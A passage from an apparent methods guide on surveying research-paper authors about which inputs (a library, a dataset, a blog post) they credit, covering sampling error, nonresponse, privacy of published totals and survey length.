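The final row may understate the library's importance. People often write a library because their own research depends on it, so the six papers that the organisers left out may have needed it more than any others. If the organisers put all the ratings back but still count each paper once, the library gets 16 of 40 (40%), the dataset 18 (45%) and the post 14 (35%). The dataset comes first either way, but the library is second or last depending on how much the organisers trust its developers' ratings. A funder should publish every row so that readers can see which conclusions depend on which choice.

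### How large a difference has to be

Forty papers are also too few for fine distinctions. If authors of ten of the 40 credit an input, its share is 25%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{40}}\approx 0.134,$$

or about 13 percentage points. The share among all papers of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%. Halving the margin would take 160 papers. The margin would shrink to about 10 points if only 100 such papers existed, since the organisers would have sampled a large part of them, but with 800 papers it would still be 13.

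Counting all 60 respondents separately would give a less precise estimate than counting each of the 40 papers once. In this example, when a paper has three respondents, they all give the same answer, so the second and third answers add no information, and counting them gives ten papers too much influence. The 60 answers are therefore only as precise as 30 independent ones.

To compare two inputs, the organisers should look at the papers that credit only one of them. Suppose 11 papers credit only the dataset, eight credit only the post and five credit both. If the inputs were equally important, a split at least as uneven as 11 to eight would happen by chance about 65% of the time. The survey therefore doesn't support ranking the dataset above the post, although their scores are 42% and 33%. With 19 papers crediting only one of the two, the split would have to be about 15 to four to be unlikely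 by chance. The organisers could report all three inputs as tied.

These calculations account only for random sampling error. In the first row of the table, the library leads the post by 30 points. That gap looks too large to be due to chance, but most of it comes from forgetting, stakes and large teams, so a bigger sample would have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Refusals, privacy and time

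Getting 40 answers would take roughly 150 invitations at the response rate that Nagaoka and colleagues achieved, about 26%. In Japan, their response rate was around 30% lower among private firms and non-profit organisations, where much alignment research takes place. Open Phil had far fewer refusals in 2020, but people on the edges of its network seemed less likely to reply.

Missing replies can matter more than the margin of error. Suppose the organisers ask about 60 papers and get replies for 40, ten of which credit the library. The true share for all 60 could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the missing 20 replies would have credited the library, to 50%, if all of them would have. Sampling by paper helps because the organisers can still check the code and references of papers for which nobody replied. If the library appears in 60% of the papers with replies but only 30% of those without,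 the survey probably overstates its importance, and the organisers can give more weight to replies about papers that didn't use it.

Privacy is harder to protect when the survey samples papers, because each paper lists its authors. Organisers should not publish which papers they sampled. Totals can also reveal one person's answer. In the worked survey, excluding ratings from people with a stake in the input changes the post's score from 18 of 60 to 17 of 59. Anyone who knows which respondent wrote the post can deduce that this person credited it. Organisers should publish such comparisons only when they exclude several people at once or group inputs together.

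Survey designers also have to decide how much of an author's time to ask for. Many respondents complained about the length of Open Phil's three-hour survey, and people often finished it over several sittings. A dozen listed inputs with four questions each would make 48 questions. The form could instead ask whether each input mattered, then ask three more questions about the four or so that did, for a total of about 24.

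With a short calendar, that might fit into half an hour. Forty half-hour interviews would take 20 hours, but the interviewers in the 1998 experiment each had 15 hours of training in their method on top of general training. Using one well-trained interviewer with no stake in the inputs would therefore require less training than using several, and that person would ask every author the questions in much the same way.
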